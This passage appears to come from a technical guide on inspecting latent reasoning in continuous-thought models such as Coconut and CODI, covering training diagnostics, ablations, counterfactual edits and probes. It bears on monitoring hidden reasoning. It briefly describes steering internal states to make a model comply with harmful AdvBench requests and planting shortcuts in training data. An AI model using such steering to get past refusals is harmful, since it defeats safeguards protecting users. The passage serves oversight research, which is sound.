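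This explanation is plausible, and the success of five-step models on eight-step graphs fits it. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million graphs, while Xu's small transformer trained on 100,000. Their graphs had more varied shapes, and their models could attend to both earlier and later positions. The difference in attention probably matters least, because Saparov and colleagues saw the same scaling behaviour in models that attend only to earlier positions. The amount of data could matter a great deal. Training Xu's transformer on mixed depths with the same number of graphs would help settle this, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

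Training on mixed depths did not remove every limit either. A model trained on problems with up to 12 steps could solve problems with 13 or 14 steps, but no more. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did not fix this.

### Why targets for the steps make learning easier

Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a simple count. Suppose that a solution chains together l operations, and that the learner must choose each one from a set C of candidates. A candidate might be "find the current node in the edge list and return the token two places before it", with other candidates returning the token one or three places before. If any operation is wrong, the search lands on an arbitrary node and the answer is almost certainly wrong. The learner then has to try up to

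$$|C|^l$$

combinations. With 10 candidates, that is 1,000 combinations for three steps and a million for six. If the loss scored each step separately, six steps would need at most 60 trials.

The count assumes that a partly correct chain earns no credit, that the learner can do no better than trial and error, and that each step requires a separate choice. On star graphs every step is the same lookup, so a learner that had to reuse one operation, as a looped model reuses its layers, would have only 10 options. Pretrained models may also start with useful lookups, which could be why they find somewhat more hidden steps than the small transformer.

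*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies et al., 2022) proves an exponential gap between learning with and without intermediate supervision for a broad family of functions. One example is bit-subset parity, in which the model sees a string of d binary digits and must say whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Suppose the subset is digits 1, 3 and 4, and the learner tries digits 1 and 3. On random strings, its answer is right only when digit 4 is 0, which is half the time, so a nearly correct subset does no better than guessing. For 20 digits, there are about a million possible subsets. If training also supplies the running parity after each relevant digit, the learner only has to work out which of the 20 digits comes next at each step.

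*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) connects this to star graphs, where finding the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity once a model has perfected the forward-copying shortcut.

Two conditions limit what the theorem implies for latent steps. First, Wies and colleagues add the intermediate results to the model's input so that later steps can read them, which is closer to a written chain of thought than to a loss on a latent state. Second, their guarantee requires enough intermediate targets. They leave open which tasks need to be broken up this way and which a model can learn from the answer alone.

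An earlier experiment gives reason for caution. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, first released in 2013, showed networks small images with three shapes and asked whether all three were the same. Every standard learning method they tested failed when trained only on the final label, but a two-part network succeeded when its first part also had intermediate targets. They suggested that a barrier in training caused the failures. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, later trained a generic five-layer network to 1% error on the same training set using only the final label. They also found that the original network made progress if it trained for more than 1,000 epochs. The intermediate targets had therefore made the task much easier but weren't necessary.

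### How far the ceiling carries over

Xu and colleagues describe star graphs as a lower bound on difficulty because each further step repeats the same lookup. That is true of executing the steps, but star graphs may be close to a worst case for discovering them. The task gives no partial credit, and their training removed the easier problems that a model could have learned first. Arithmetic, code and ordinary text contain local cues and problems of many depths, which may make hidden steps easier to discover. The maximum number of steps could be lower on other tasks, either because the steps all differ or because one forward pass cannot represent them.

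Ordinary text also shows a different trend, as planning ability clearly grows with model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models output "an" because they have already planned "accountant" as the next word. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently on simple tasks like this, which require planning just one word ahead and are far shallower than a five-step search.

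There is little later evidence on star graphs. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that two smaller Qwen3 models tuned only on answers again stopped early, at depths three and four by Xu's count, while the same models reached several times that depth when the steps were supervised. No published star-graph result seems to cover the frontier models released since GPT-5.4. The ceiling has therefore been found only for one task, a few training recipes and models up to early 2026. Arguments that models must write out complex reasoning where people can monitor it need broader evidence.

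The ceiling is most useful to an inspector as a reason to suspect shortcuts. If a model trained only on answers to problems of one fixed depth appears to solve twenty-step problems in a single forward pass, it is more likely to be using a shortcut than computing twenty latent steps. The inspector should look for a shortcut before trying to decode anything. The ceiling doesn't apply to Coconut and CODI, because both learned from gold traces.

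## How latent states go unused or drift during training

If a single forward pass limits how many hidden steps training can find, giving the model more passes is an obvious remedy. Six continuous thoughts raise GPT-2's longest chain of computation from 12 layers to 84. But the model still has to learn to use those layers. In their study of trajectory and space supervision, Chen and colleagues tested whether it does so when the loss depends only on the answer.

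### Accuracy with and without latent steps

They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug for up to 25 epochs and recorded the best accuracy of each version:

| Before the answer, the model produces | What the loss scores | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 43.1% |
| Nothing | Answer | 18.7% |
| Six continuous thoughts | Answer | 18.3% |
| Continuous thoughts, added in stages | Answer | 18.7% |
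| Six continuous thoughts | Answer, and distance from the averaged token vectors of each gold step | 13.1% |
| Six continuous thoughts | Answer, and reconstruction of each gold step by a decoder | 18.2% |

Chen and colleagues list a second figure, 9.8%, for six thoughts trained on the answer alone. They tested this setup with and without an extra projection, and neither version outperformed direct answers. They also classify the last two rows as outcome supervision, but both use gold traces, so they fall outside answer-only training as defined here.

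Even the models in the answer-only rows had seen gold traces, because every model started from a GPT-2 already trained for 11 epochs on written solutions. This makes the failure more striking, since the models had already learned the calculations in written form. It also means the experiment can't show what a model would develop if it had never seen a trace.

In the earlier test by Hao and colleagues, the model scored 14.4% on GSM8K with continuous thoughts trained only on the answer and 16.5% with direct answers. Chen repeated the test with a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 33.8% with answer-only thoughts and 33.0% without them. That gap is about as large as the variation Hao and colleagues report for their own figures. On ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, Chen's two versions both scored 78.6%, while Hao's model scored 93.8% with direct answers and 52.4% with answer-only thoughts.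 The thoughts didn't help in either study, but such different baselines suggest that the training setup matters a great deal.

Other training recipes might work. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tries to induce continuous thoughts by changing the mix of training problems from stage to stage, whereas earlier methods typically relied on written traces. This fits the evidence from graph search that easier problems can partly replace step supervision.

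### Where the training signal goes

The loss can change a thought only through its gradient, so Chen and colleagues measured the size of the gradient at each of the six positions:

$$G(t) = \left\lVert \frac{dL}{dz_t} \right\rVert_2$$

G(t) is the rate at which the loss changes when thought t moves slightly in the direction that affects the loss most. In the answer-only GPT-2, G(t) was large for the first thought and small for the second to sixth. The validation loss fell early in training, then leveled off and eventually rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the first thought and never learned to use the later ones. The loss curve adds little support for this, since ordinary overfitting would produce the same curve.

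They call the pattern "gradient attenuation", which sounds like the vanishing gradients of older recurrent networks. Vanishing gradients would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose the answer could see only the sixth thought. The gradient would then have to travel back through the whole chain:

$$\frac{dL}{dz_1} = \frac{dL}{dz_6}\cdot\frac{dz_6}{dz_5}\cdots\frac{dz_2}{dz_1}$$

In Chen's model, the first thought received the most signal. If each of the five links had halved the signal, the first thought would have received 1/32 as much as the sixth.

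The difference comes from attention, which lets the answer tokens attend to every thought directly, so the gradient can reach each thought without passing through the others. *GradCuit* (2026), a method that adjusts latent states at test time, uses self-attention to give gradients this direct path. The first thought also influences the answer through the later thoughts. Its influence can pass through any subset of the five later thoughts, including none, so it has 32 routes to the answer, while the sixth thought has only one. Contributions along these routes can shrink or cancel, but some bias towards the first position would be unsurprising even in a model that used all six thoughts.

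Attention can make the imbalance much larger. If a head at the answer position puts a weight of 0.9 on the first thought and 0.02 on each of the other five, the first thought's value receives 45 times as much gradient as any other's. The first thought then improves faster, so attending to it becomes more useful. Chen and colleagues compare this to gradient starvation, in which features that a network learns early suppress the learning of others. A model that settles into this pattern uses at most 24 of the 84 sequential layers available.

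The model can also answer directly from the question, without using the latent thoughts. Cui and colleagues checked which tokens a Coconut model attended to most when it wrote its answer. On a ProsQA problem, the top ten all came from the question, excluding one token that always attracts attention. On a GSM8K problem, most of the top ten were latent positions. These are single examples, and attention weights don't measure influence, but they show that the same method can produce quite different attention patterns on different tasks.

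G(t) is also an indirect measure of use. Once a model is confident in the right answers, the gradient becomes small at every position, so the ratios between positions are more informative than the absolute values. G(t) also depends on the scale of the latent states. If a network stored one latent state at ten times its previous size and divided it by ten before using it, the output would stay the same, but the gradient for that state would fall to a tenth. Multiplying G(t) by the size of the latent state corrects for this.

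### What a drift plot shows

Chen and colleagues also averaged the model's last-layer latent states at each training epoch and plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They included the embeddings of written reasoning in the plot as a fixed reference. Over the epochs, the average moved away from this reference into a region with no apparent structure.

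The movement is real, because points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot. Projecting points onto perpendicular axes can shrink the distance between them but never lengthen it, so two points that look close may be far apart in the other 766 dimensions.

Distance can't show whether the states lost information. Networks A and B, for example, stored the same information in different codes. If training added the same large vector to every latent state, the average would move far, but a retrained probe would work as well as before. An average also doesn't show whether the states for different problems still differ from one another. It would be useful to compare this plot with the same plot for a model whose latent steps do improve its accuracy, since its states might well move away from the written ones too.

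Other work gives little reason to treat distance as a measure of quality. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five versions of a vision-language model whose latent states were supposed to match features of the relevant image region. Accuracy fell as the match improved, with a correlation of −0.94. Most of that correlation comes from two versions with very close matches and poor accuracy, and the relationship is slightly positive among the other three, so the result doesn't show that a close match does harm. But between two versions, the similarity score rose from 0.555 to 0.777 while accuracy dropped from 70.2% to 57.1%, so a developer who tracked only the match would have chosen the worse model. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) measured how far latent inputs strayed from the matching tokens of a written solution, and found comparatively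 weak evidence of a link with accuracy.

Collapse is more worrying than drift because latent states that are identical across problems can't carry anything specific to a problem, whatever code the model uses. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that Coconut's latent states for twenty problems converged to nearly the same points after two latent steps. The comparison used a three-dimensional projection, so the states may still have differed in directions that the plot left out. *SIM-CoT* reports that adding latent positions can also make training unstable, and that in the failed models the different latent states within a problem became alike and decoded mostly to numbers.

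Chen and colleagues argue that the uneven gradient causes the drift, because later thoughts get too little training signal to keep them stable. This is plausible, but the two measurements alone don't establish it.

### The Unified Latent Probe and decay along the chain

Chen and colleagues measured information more directly by training a decoder to write out each gold step from the matching latent state. They froze the most accurate checkpoint of every latent model, pooled the latent states, and passed each state through a linear layer into a pretrained GPT-2. They call this method the Unified Latent Probe. Its loss is low when the decoder assigns a high probability to the correct step.

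This loss sets a lower bound on the information in the state. Let H(s_t) be the uncertainty about step t before anyone sees the state, and let ℓ_t be the decoder's average loss on the whole step. Then

$$I(z_t; s_t) = H(s_t) - H(s_t \mid z_t) \ge H(s_t) - \ell_t$$

because no decoder can average a lower loss than the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. For example, if the step is equally likely to be any of eight, H is 3 bits. A decoder with a loss of 1 bit shows that the state carries at least 2 bits about the step. A loss of 3 bits shows nothing, because the information may be missing or the decoder may be unable to extract it.

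The bound applies to problems outside the decoder's training data and to the loss summed over the whole step. Chen and colleagues average over tokens, so their values are better for ranking models than for measuring bits. In a check with smaller decoders, a two-layer transformer had a loss of 0.824 on the answer-only model and 0.722 on a model trained by staged replacement of written steps. A simpler network given the same states had losses of 1.861 and 1.755. The ranking held across all the models, but the values depended heavily on the decoder, so a loss is hard to interpret without another from the same decoder. A shared decoder may also give a higher loss to a model that encodes information in an unusual way, because one linear layer has to translate the states of every model.

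Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the recoverable information strictly limits accuracy is stronger than their results support. A step-supervised model trained to match averaged token vectors had the worst loss, 1.097, but its accuracy of 23.2% was higher than the answer-only model's 18.3%.

When they broke the loss down by position, it rose from the first latent step to the sixth in every model. They call this information decay and attribute it to small errors that accumulate as each step builds on the last. But a rising loss doesn't by itself show that information is falling, because the step's uncertainty, H(s_t), can also change along the chain. The guaranteed information is the uncertainty minus the loss. If the first step has an uncertainty of 3 bits and a loss of 1, and the fifth has an uncertainty of 5 bits and a loss of 2, the loss doubles but the guaranteed information rises from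 2 bits to 3. Later steps also occur only in longer problems, which may be harder.

For collecting the probe's data, the paper's appendix describes an input that includes the previous gold step as text before each group of latent states. If the measurement by position used that input, the model saw a correct intermediate result before every step, which makes accumulated error a less plausible explanation.

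The probe also tests only for the steps in the gold trace, so a network that uses another valid method, as network C does, could get a poor score. A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't reasoning, especially if it was never trained on written steps.

### What to log during training

An inspector with access to a training run should set aside a few hundred problems at the start and save the latent states for them at every epoch and whenever the training stage changes. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) found that accuracy could rise during training while answers became less responsive to edits that changed the correct answer.

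| Possible failure | What to log | Warning sign | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steps add nothing | Accuracy beside that of a model trained to answer directly on the same data | No gap between the two | The problems are too easy to need extra steps |
| Signal gathers on one thought | G(t) times the size of the thought, at each position; attention from the answer to the question and to each thought | One position dominates and the others stay near zero | The first thought has more routes to the answer |
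| Drift over training | Accuracy of a probe fitted at an early epoch and of one refitted at each epoch | The old probe fails | If the refitted probe works, only the code has changed |
| Collapse | Spread of the latent states across problems, at each position, in all dimensions | The spread shrinks towards zero | The problems in the sample have similar steps |
| Decay along the chain | Decoder loss at each step, minus the loss of a decoder that receives no latent state | The advantage over that decoder shrinks at later steps | Different problems contribute to different steps |

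For the last row, the inspector should use problems with the same number of steps and give the model no gold steps as input. The inspector should also train one decoder on latent states shuffled between problems. If this decoder does as well as the one trained on the correct states, the latent states aren't contributing anything specific to each problem.

Chen's work doesn't give thresholds for these measurements. Its gradient and drift results come from one small model on arithmetic, and the repeats on Llama and ProntoQA mainly compared accuracy. Inspectors can get a more reliable baseline by training their own model a second time with step supervision and taking the same measurements. In Chen's step-supervised runs, the gradient spiked whenever a new latent step entered training, provided that the optimizer was reset at that point. A run that adds latent steps without such a spike is worth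 inspecting further.

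## Testing whether the latent steps affect the answer

Gradients logged during training can suggest, but not prove, that a model doesn't use its latent steps. A more direct test is to remove or alter the steps in the trained model and see whether the answer changes. If the model answers 408 with or without a latent state, finding the value 48 in that state doesn't explain the answer.

### Stopping the latent steps early

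Dilgren and Wiegreffe made Coconut and CODI models answer early by inserting the closing marker after zero to five continuous thoughts instead of six. For each problem, they recorded the first match, the smallest number of thoughts that gave the same answer as all six. They also recorded the stable match, the number after which the answer no longer changed.

Suppose a model's answers to 12 × 34 after zero to six thoughts are 360, 408, 48, 408, 408, 408 and 408. The first match comes after one thought and the stable match after three, or 50% of the thoughts available. Here are the average stable matches, with models that write out their steps for comparison:

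| Task | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug (arithmetic) | GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA (logic) | GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ProntoQA (logic) | GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| ProntoQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On both logic tasks, the latent models almost always gave their final answer without any thoughts. On arithmetic they needed some, but the number varied widely between problems. Coconut on Llama needed 1.4 thoughts on average, with a standard deviation of about two, so it probably needed none for many problems and several for a few.

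A thought could also make the model more confident without changing its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tracked the probability of the final answer as they allowed the model more thoughts. The probability stayed close to 1 on the logic tasks and rose on arithmetic.

Li and colleagues also stopped models early, but they counted a problem as solved by step k if the model had given the correct answer after any of the first k thoughts. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, this count levelled off within a few thoughts. On GSM8K it often kept rising, in several models up to the sixth thought. The count can never fall, even when a model's answer changes from right to wrong, so, unlike the stable match, it would make a model with fluctuating answers appear to benefit from every extra thought.

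An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need its thoughts, but the model could still have worked through the steps in its layers while it read the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept this possibility, and they also accept that a model may search in its thoughts when it has time to finish them. A changed answer can also mislead. CODI always had six thoughts before its answer in training, so it might fail after two only because stopping there is unfamiliar.

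### Comparing with the same model answering directly

Even if the latent thoughts are unnecessary on ProsQA, differences in training could explain why Coconut is so accurate there. With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut got 98.0% right, while a model trained to answer directly got 76.0%. Coconut had also learned from gold reasoning traces, which the direct model never saw, and had trained for 50 epochs instead of 25.

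To separate these effects, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Cywinski and colleagues to train a single model that can answer in three modes. It can write out its steps, use continuous thoughts, or answer directly. The loss includes a term for each mode, and markers after the question select the mode at test time. Since all the modes share the same weights, a difference between them can't come from one model having seen more data.

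In this table, each cell gives the accuracy of direct answers and then the accuracy with thoughts:

| Method and base model | ProsQA, separate models | ProsQA, one model | GSM8k-Aug, separate models | GSM8k-Aug, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 76.0 / 98.0 | 94.2 / 94.2 | 16.8 / 33.1 | 22.4 / 22.1 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 76.0 / 81.6 | 79.8 / 80.0 | 16.8 / 42.2 | 27.8 / 33.7 |
| Coconut, Llama | 87.8 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 30.1 / 35.7 | 29.2 / 30.1 |
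| CODI, Llama | 87.8 / 99.0 | 96.8 / 96.4 | 30.1 / 56.0 | 36.1 / 33.7 |

On ProsQA, the advantage of using thoughts over answering directly nearly disappears, and on ProntoQA the two modes also stay within 0.4 points of each other. For Coconut on GPT-2, the advantage shrinks mainly because direct-answer accuracy rises from 76.0% to 94.2%. The richer training apparently taught the model to answer these questions without intermediate steps.

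The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. The gap shrank there too, but largely because the models got worse at using thoughts. CODI on Llama fell from 56.0% to 33.7%. Training the same weights to answer directly may have made the model rely less on its thoughts, in which case the control changed the behaviour it was meant to measure. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a loss of 2.4 points from thoughts, but they note that Cywinski and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points with the same kind of model. Thoughts may well help a little on arithmetic, but these runs don't establish how much.

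### Replacing all the latent states

Stopping early removes positions from the computation as well as the information they hold. Replacement keeps the positions and changes only their contents. Researchers use four main kinds:

| Replacement | What it preserves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Only the position | The model has never met such a state, so it may fail for that reason alone |
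| The average state over many problems | Whatever the problems have in common | The average may not resemble any real state |
| Random noise, scaled to the size of the original state | The size | The direction means nothing to the model |
| States from another problem | Everything typical of a real state | The model may receive the other problem's answer |

When Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced the latent thoughts with average states, the models' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on the logic tasks. On GSM8k-Aug, accuracy dropped by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2, and by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI on Llama.

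The two Llama models fell to about 30% and 31%, close to the 30.1% scored by the model trained to answer directly. This would be expected if the averages only removed useful information. But the GPT-2 models fell to about 7% and 11%, well below the direct model's 16.8%. The averages may have pushed them toward wrong answers, or training with thoughts may have left them worse at answering without any. The size of the drop therefore overstates how much the thoughts contributed.

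The result can depend on the kind of replacement. Jin and colleagues replaced all six thoughts in a Llama-based CODI model they had trained on ProsQA. Averages changed 0.4% of the answers, noise changed 1.4%, and zeros changed 36.9%. Since noise of the right size had so little effect, the model seems to need inputs of roughly normal size at those positions, but not the thoughts' specific contents. An inspector who tried only zeros would instead have concluded that the thoughts mattered a great deal.

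Jin and colleagues repeated these tests at many points in training. They trained two of their Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, but one had to write out the number while the other chose between the correct number and a wrong one. Replacing all the thoughts with noise changed this share of the answers:

| Task | First checkpoint tested | Last checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9% | 0.0% |
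| GSM8K, two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| GSM8K, open-ended | 64.1% | 87.4% |

On GSM8K, the effect of thoughts from other problems likewise fell with two options, from 33.3% to 11.3%, and rose with open-ended answers, from 88.7% to 93.2%.

The percentages for the two formats aren't directly comparable. A model guessing between two options would still repeat its original answer about half the time, so complete disruption would change only about 50% of answers. But this limit stays the same throughout training, so it can't explain the opposite trends. The number of thoughts increased from two to six on GSM8K, which might explain part of the rise in the open-ended format. It can't explain the fall on ProsQA, where sensitivity also declined when Jin and colleagues replaced only the first thought or the first two. The GSM8K comparison uses one training run per format, so the cause of the difference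 is still uncertain.

Accuracy did not indicate which model's answers depended on its latent thoughts. When questions had two answer options, Coconut scored 86.8% and a model that wrote out its steps scored 82.8%, even though Coconut's thoughts had lost most of their influence. When answers were open-ended, Coconut scored 35.6% and the other model 44.6%, even though Coconut's thoughts had become more influential.

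It also helps to separate harmful changes from helpful ones. On the two-option task, replacing the thoughts with zeros made 8.1% of right answers wrong and 18.0% of wrong answers right. Jin and colleagues suggest that the original thoughts sometimes interfere with correct answers. This may be true, but with only two options, any switch away from the wrong one is a correction, so a model that was less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones would produce the same pattern.

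### Swapping and steering thoughts in larger models

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They swapped reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Swapping Coconut's thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, and accuracy never fell by more than 3.4 points. Swapping written steps changed 53% to 75% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points.

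They conclude that the thoughts act as placeholders. That seems about right for these models on MMLU, but the models were trained to use thoughts on ProntoQA, not on exam questions. The comparison with text is also uneven because written reasoning often includes its conclusion, so the swap can give the model another question's answer, which it can copy without repeating any of the reasoning.

The steering test used harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones, then shifted the model's internal states just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as safe. If those states influenced the response, the shift should make the model comply more often. Shifting the states at the latent thoughts succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, while shifting those at the written steps succeeded in 12% to 58%. For one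 of the four models, Qwen 2.5, the rates were close, at 9.6% and 11.9%.

This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a state could hold the 48 in a calculation without affecting whether the model refuses a request. Coconut also had only five thoughts, while written reasoning usually uses many more tokens, so the intervention on the text probably changed far more states.

### Changing one step at a time

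Replacing all the latent states at once can't show which ones matter. Li and colleagues set one of the six latent states to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. In several cases, a middle step had the largest effect. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and stronger base models were less sensitive.

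Li and colleagues compared six ways of replacing a latent state in a CODI model and found a similar pattern across the steps, though the overall rates varied. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from using zeros as the replacement. They still warn that zeroing a state can push the model into conditions it would never normally encounter.

Removing one thought at a time can also underestimate how much the thoughts affect the answer, because the same information may exist in several places. If the second and fourth thoughts both hold the 48, removing either one leaves a copy, so neither appears to matter. Removing both would show that the answer depends on the 48. Six thoughts have only 63 combinations to remove, so an inspector can test them all.

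A model that loses the 48 can also recalculate it in a later thought from the 12 and 34 in the question. An inspector can prevent this by holding the later thoughts at their original values, but those values may already contain results that depended on the 48. Holding them fixed measures only the part of a step's effect that doesn't pass through later thoughts, while letting them change measures the total effect. The two results can differ a lot, so an inspector should report which one they measured.

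Li and colleagues also traced how a change spreads from step to step. They zeroed step t, made the model answer after a later step s, and measured how far the probabilities of the answer tokens had moved:

$$W_{t,s} = \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\left(p^{(s)} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \leftarrow 0}\right)$$

Here p⁽ˢ⁾ is the model's normal probability distribution for the next answer token after step s, and the second distribution comes from the run with step t set to zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero if the two are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over the tokens of the correct answer and over the test problems.

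In models that wrote out their reasoning, most of the influence passed from one step to the next. In latent models it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last, so the third thought may not depend mainly on the second. But W measures only effects on the answer. If step 1 stores 48 and the model doesn't add it to 360 until step 6, removing it could have little effect on an answer given after step 2, even if step 2 also holds the 48. In some of the apparent skips, information may therefore have passed through every step without affecting the answer until the end.

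### Editing the problem so that the answer must change

All the tests so far alter the model's computation. An inspector can also leave the model alone and change the problem. ProsQA suits this well because a program can work out the correct answer to any edited version. A simplified question looks like this:

- Tom is a bompus. Every bompus is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a zhorpus.
- Is Tom a zhorpus or a terpus?

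The answer is zhorpus. If the third sentence becomes "Every wumpus is a terpus", the answer must change to terpus. Real questions also include many statements that don't lead to the answer.

Jin and colleagues looked for a single-sentence edit of this kind for each of the 500 test questions. A search program checked that the original answer no longer followed from the statements and that the other option now did. This produced 405 pairs of questions. No single edit could change the answer to the other 95 because each had a second route to the original answer.

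They then measured the share of originally correct answers that followed the edit, which they call counterfactual responsiveness:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{pairs answered correctly both before and after the edit}}{\text{pairs answered correctly before the edit}}$$

For Coconut on GPT-2, accuracy rose between epochs 11 and 20 while responsiveness fell. In counts, out of 405 pairs:

| | Epoch 11 | Epoch 20 |
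|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original question | 295 (72.8%) | 367 (90.6%) |
| Correct on the edited question | 246 (60.7%) | 113 (27.9%) |
| Correct on both | 205 | 104 |
| CFR | 205 / 295 = 69.5% | 104 / 367 = 28.3% |

The larger denominator explains only a small part of the drop. If the model had still answered 205 pairs correctly on both versions, CFR would have been 205/367, or 56%, but the number of such pairs roughly halved. A model that guessed between the two options would score about 50%, so a score of 28.3% means that the model tended to keep its old answer. At epoch 20, it kept its old answer for 240 of the 367 pairs.

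The sharpest fall came between epochs 15 and 16, from 220 of 322 pairs to 128 of 339. At that point, a third thought replaced the third written step, so problems with three steps no longer had any written reasoning. When Jin and colleagues postponed this stage, the fall came later too. Two more training runs with different random seeds showed a similar drop. The model was therefore still writing out part of its reasoning at epoch 11, when its responsiveness was high.

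Coconut's CFR had fallen to 16.6% by the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. CODI's was only 3.8%, and CODI had hardly responded to edits even early in training. A model that wrote out all its steps reached 72.5%, although its accuracy on the original questions was lower, at 75.6%. A model that answered directly got 80.2% of the original questions right but followed only 0.3% of the edits, so it must have relied largely on something other than the chain of statements. It might, for instance, have chosen the option that appeared among more of the categories linked to Tom, since editing one sentence would barely change that count.

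To check whether edits simply disrupt the model, Jin and colleagues edited 345 of the same questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged. Late in training, Coconut got 96.8% of these right, compared with 20.9% when the edit changed the answer, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the low score. But a model unaffected by edits would also do well on the harmless ones, so this check can't show whether the changed sentence had no effect on Coconut or was encoded but not used. A high CFR is also ambiguous, because a shortcut that depended on the edited sentence would produce one too.

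### Planting a shortcut in the training data

Another way to look for shortcuts is to create one deliberately and see whether the model uses it. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues arranged the MMLU training questions so that about 75% of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after normal training.

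Another experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each training question came with an added passage that was related to the correct answer but didn't state it. The model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without them stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

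These results show that Coconut training doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut, but not that continuous thoughts encourage it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of answers based on a misleading passage jumped from about 20% after the first epoch, when the model still wrote out its steps, to nearly 100% after the second, when continuous thoughts had begun to replace them. But by then the model had also seen every shortcut in the training data twice. The paper doesn't report an equivalent run with written steps throughout, which would be needed to tell whether the continuous thoughts or the extra training caused the jump.

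### Moving states between the original and edited problems

A model can follow an edit to a problem by working from the new question, without using its latent states. To test the states themselves, Jin and colleagues moved them between the original and edited versions of each ProsQA problem. If the states encoded the path to the answer, the model should have tended to give the other version's answer.

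Moving latent states between paired questions changed only 2 of 2,430 answers across 405 pairs, both directions and three checkpoints. The result was the same whether the first two states were moved or all of them. One of the checkpoints was epoch 15, when the model still followed 68% of the edits, so at that stage it seems to have followed them using the question and the remaining written steps. The moved states might still have contained the route, because the model could see its own question throughout and may have relied on that instead.

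Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. Jin and colleagues therefore measured how much noise reduced the model's preference for its chosen option over the other, in 68 pairs where the model followed the edit at epoch 15 but not at epochs 16 or 48. On the edited questions, noise typically cut the odds in favour of the chosen option by a factor of 5.5 at epoch 15, 1.8 at epoch 16 and 1.2 at epoch 48. The thoughts therefore had some influence early on but then lost most of it. They also lost influence in 41 pairs where the model followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48, so this loss alone doesn't explain why the model stopped following the edits in the 68 pairs.

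Moving latent states between problems could be more informative on open-ended arithmetic, where replacing the thoughts changes most answers. Suppose a state from 12 × 35 carries the intermediate value 60, and it replaces the state that holds 48 in a run on 12 × 34. If the model uses that value as expected, its answer should change from 408 to 420. A damaged computation could produce any wrong number, so getting 420 would be much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone.

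## Reading intermediate results from latent states

An inspector has to find the latent state that holds a 48 before swapping the 48 for a 60. Finding it requires reading many states on many problems and noting where the intermediate values appear.

### Vocabulary projection

Vocabulary projection takes the latent state h after some layer ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the output matrix W:

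$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W \, \text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The method needs no training, only access to the weights and activations.

The inspector must choose which layers to read. A continuous thought is a last-layer state, so the last layer is the natural place to start, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe read all their models there. Earlier layers can show when a value forms, but each extra layer adds a chance of an accidental match. It is safer to choose the layers on a few practice problems and keep that choice for the rest. Averaging over layers can hide a value that forms late. If its probability is 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.9 in four successive layers, the average is only 0.45.

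The inspector must also decide how many of the top words to accept. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accepted ten. In three of their four arithmetic models, the top ten words held at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem. In CODI on Llama, reaching 90% took about 5,000 words, so the top ten show much less of what the projection contains.

One example, which Coconut on GPT-2 solved correctly, asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The gold trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The seven states are numbered from 0, the state at the opening marker, to 6, the state at the position of the model's sixth and last thought.

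| State | Top word | Some other words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | answer marker | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd), 30 (10th) |
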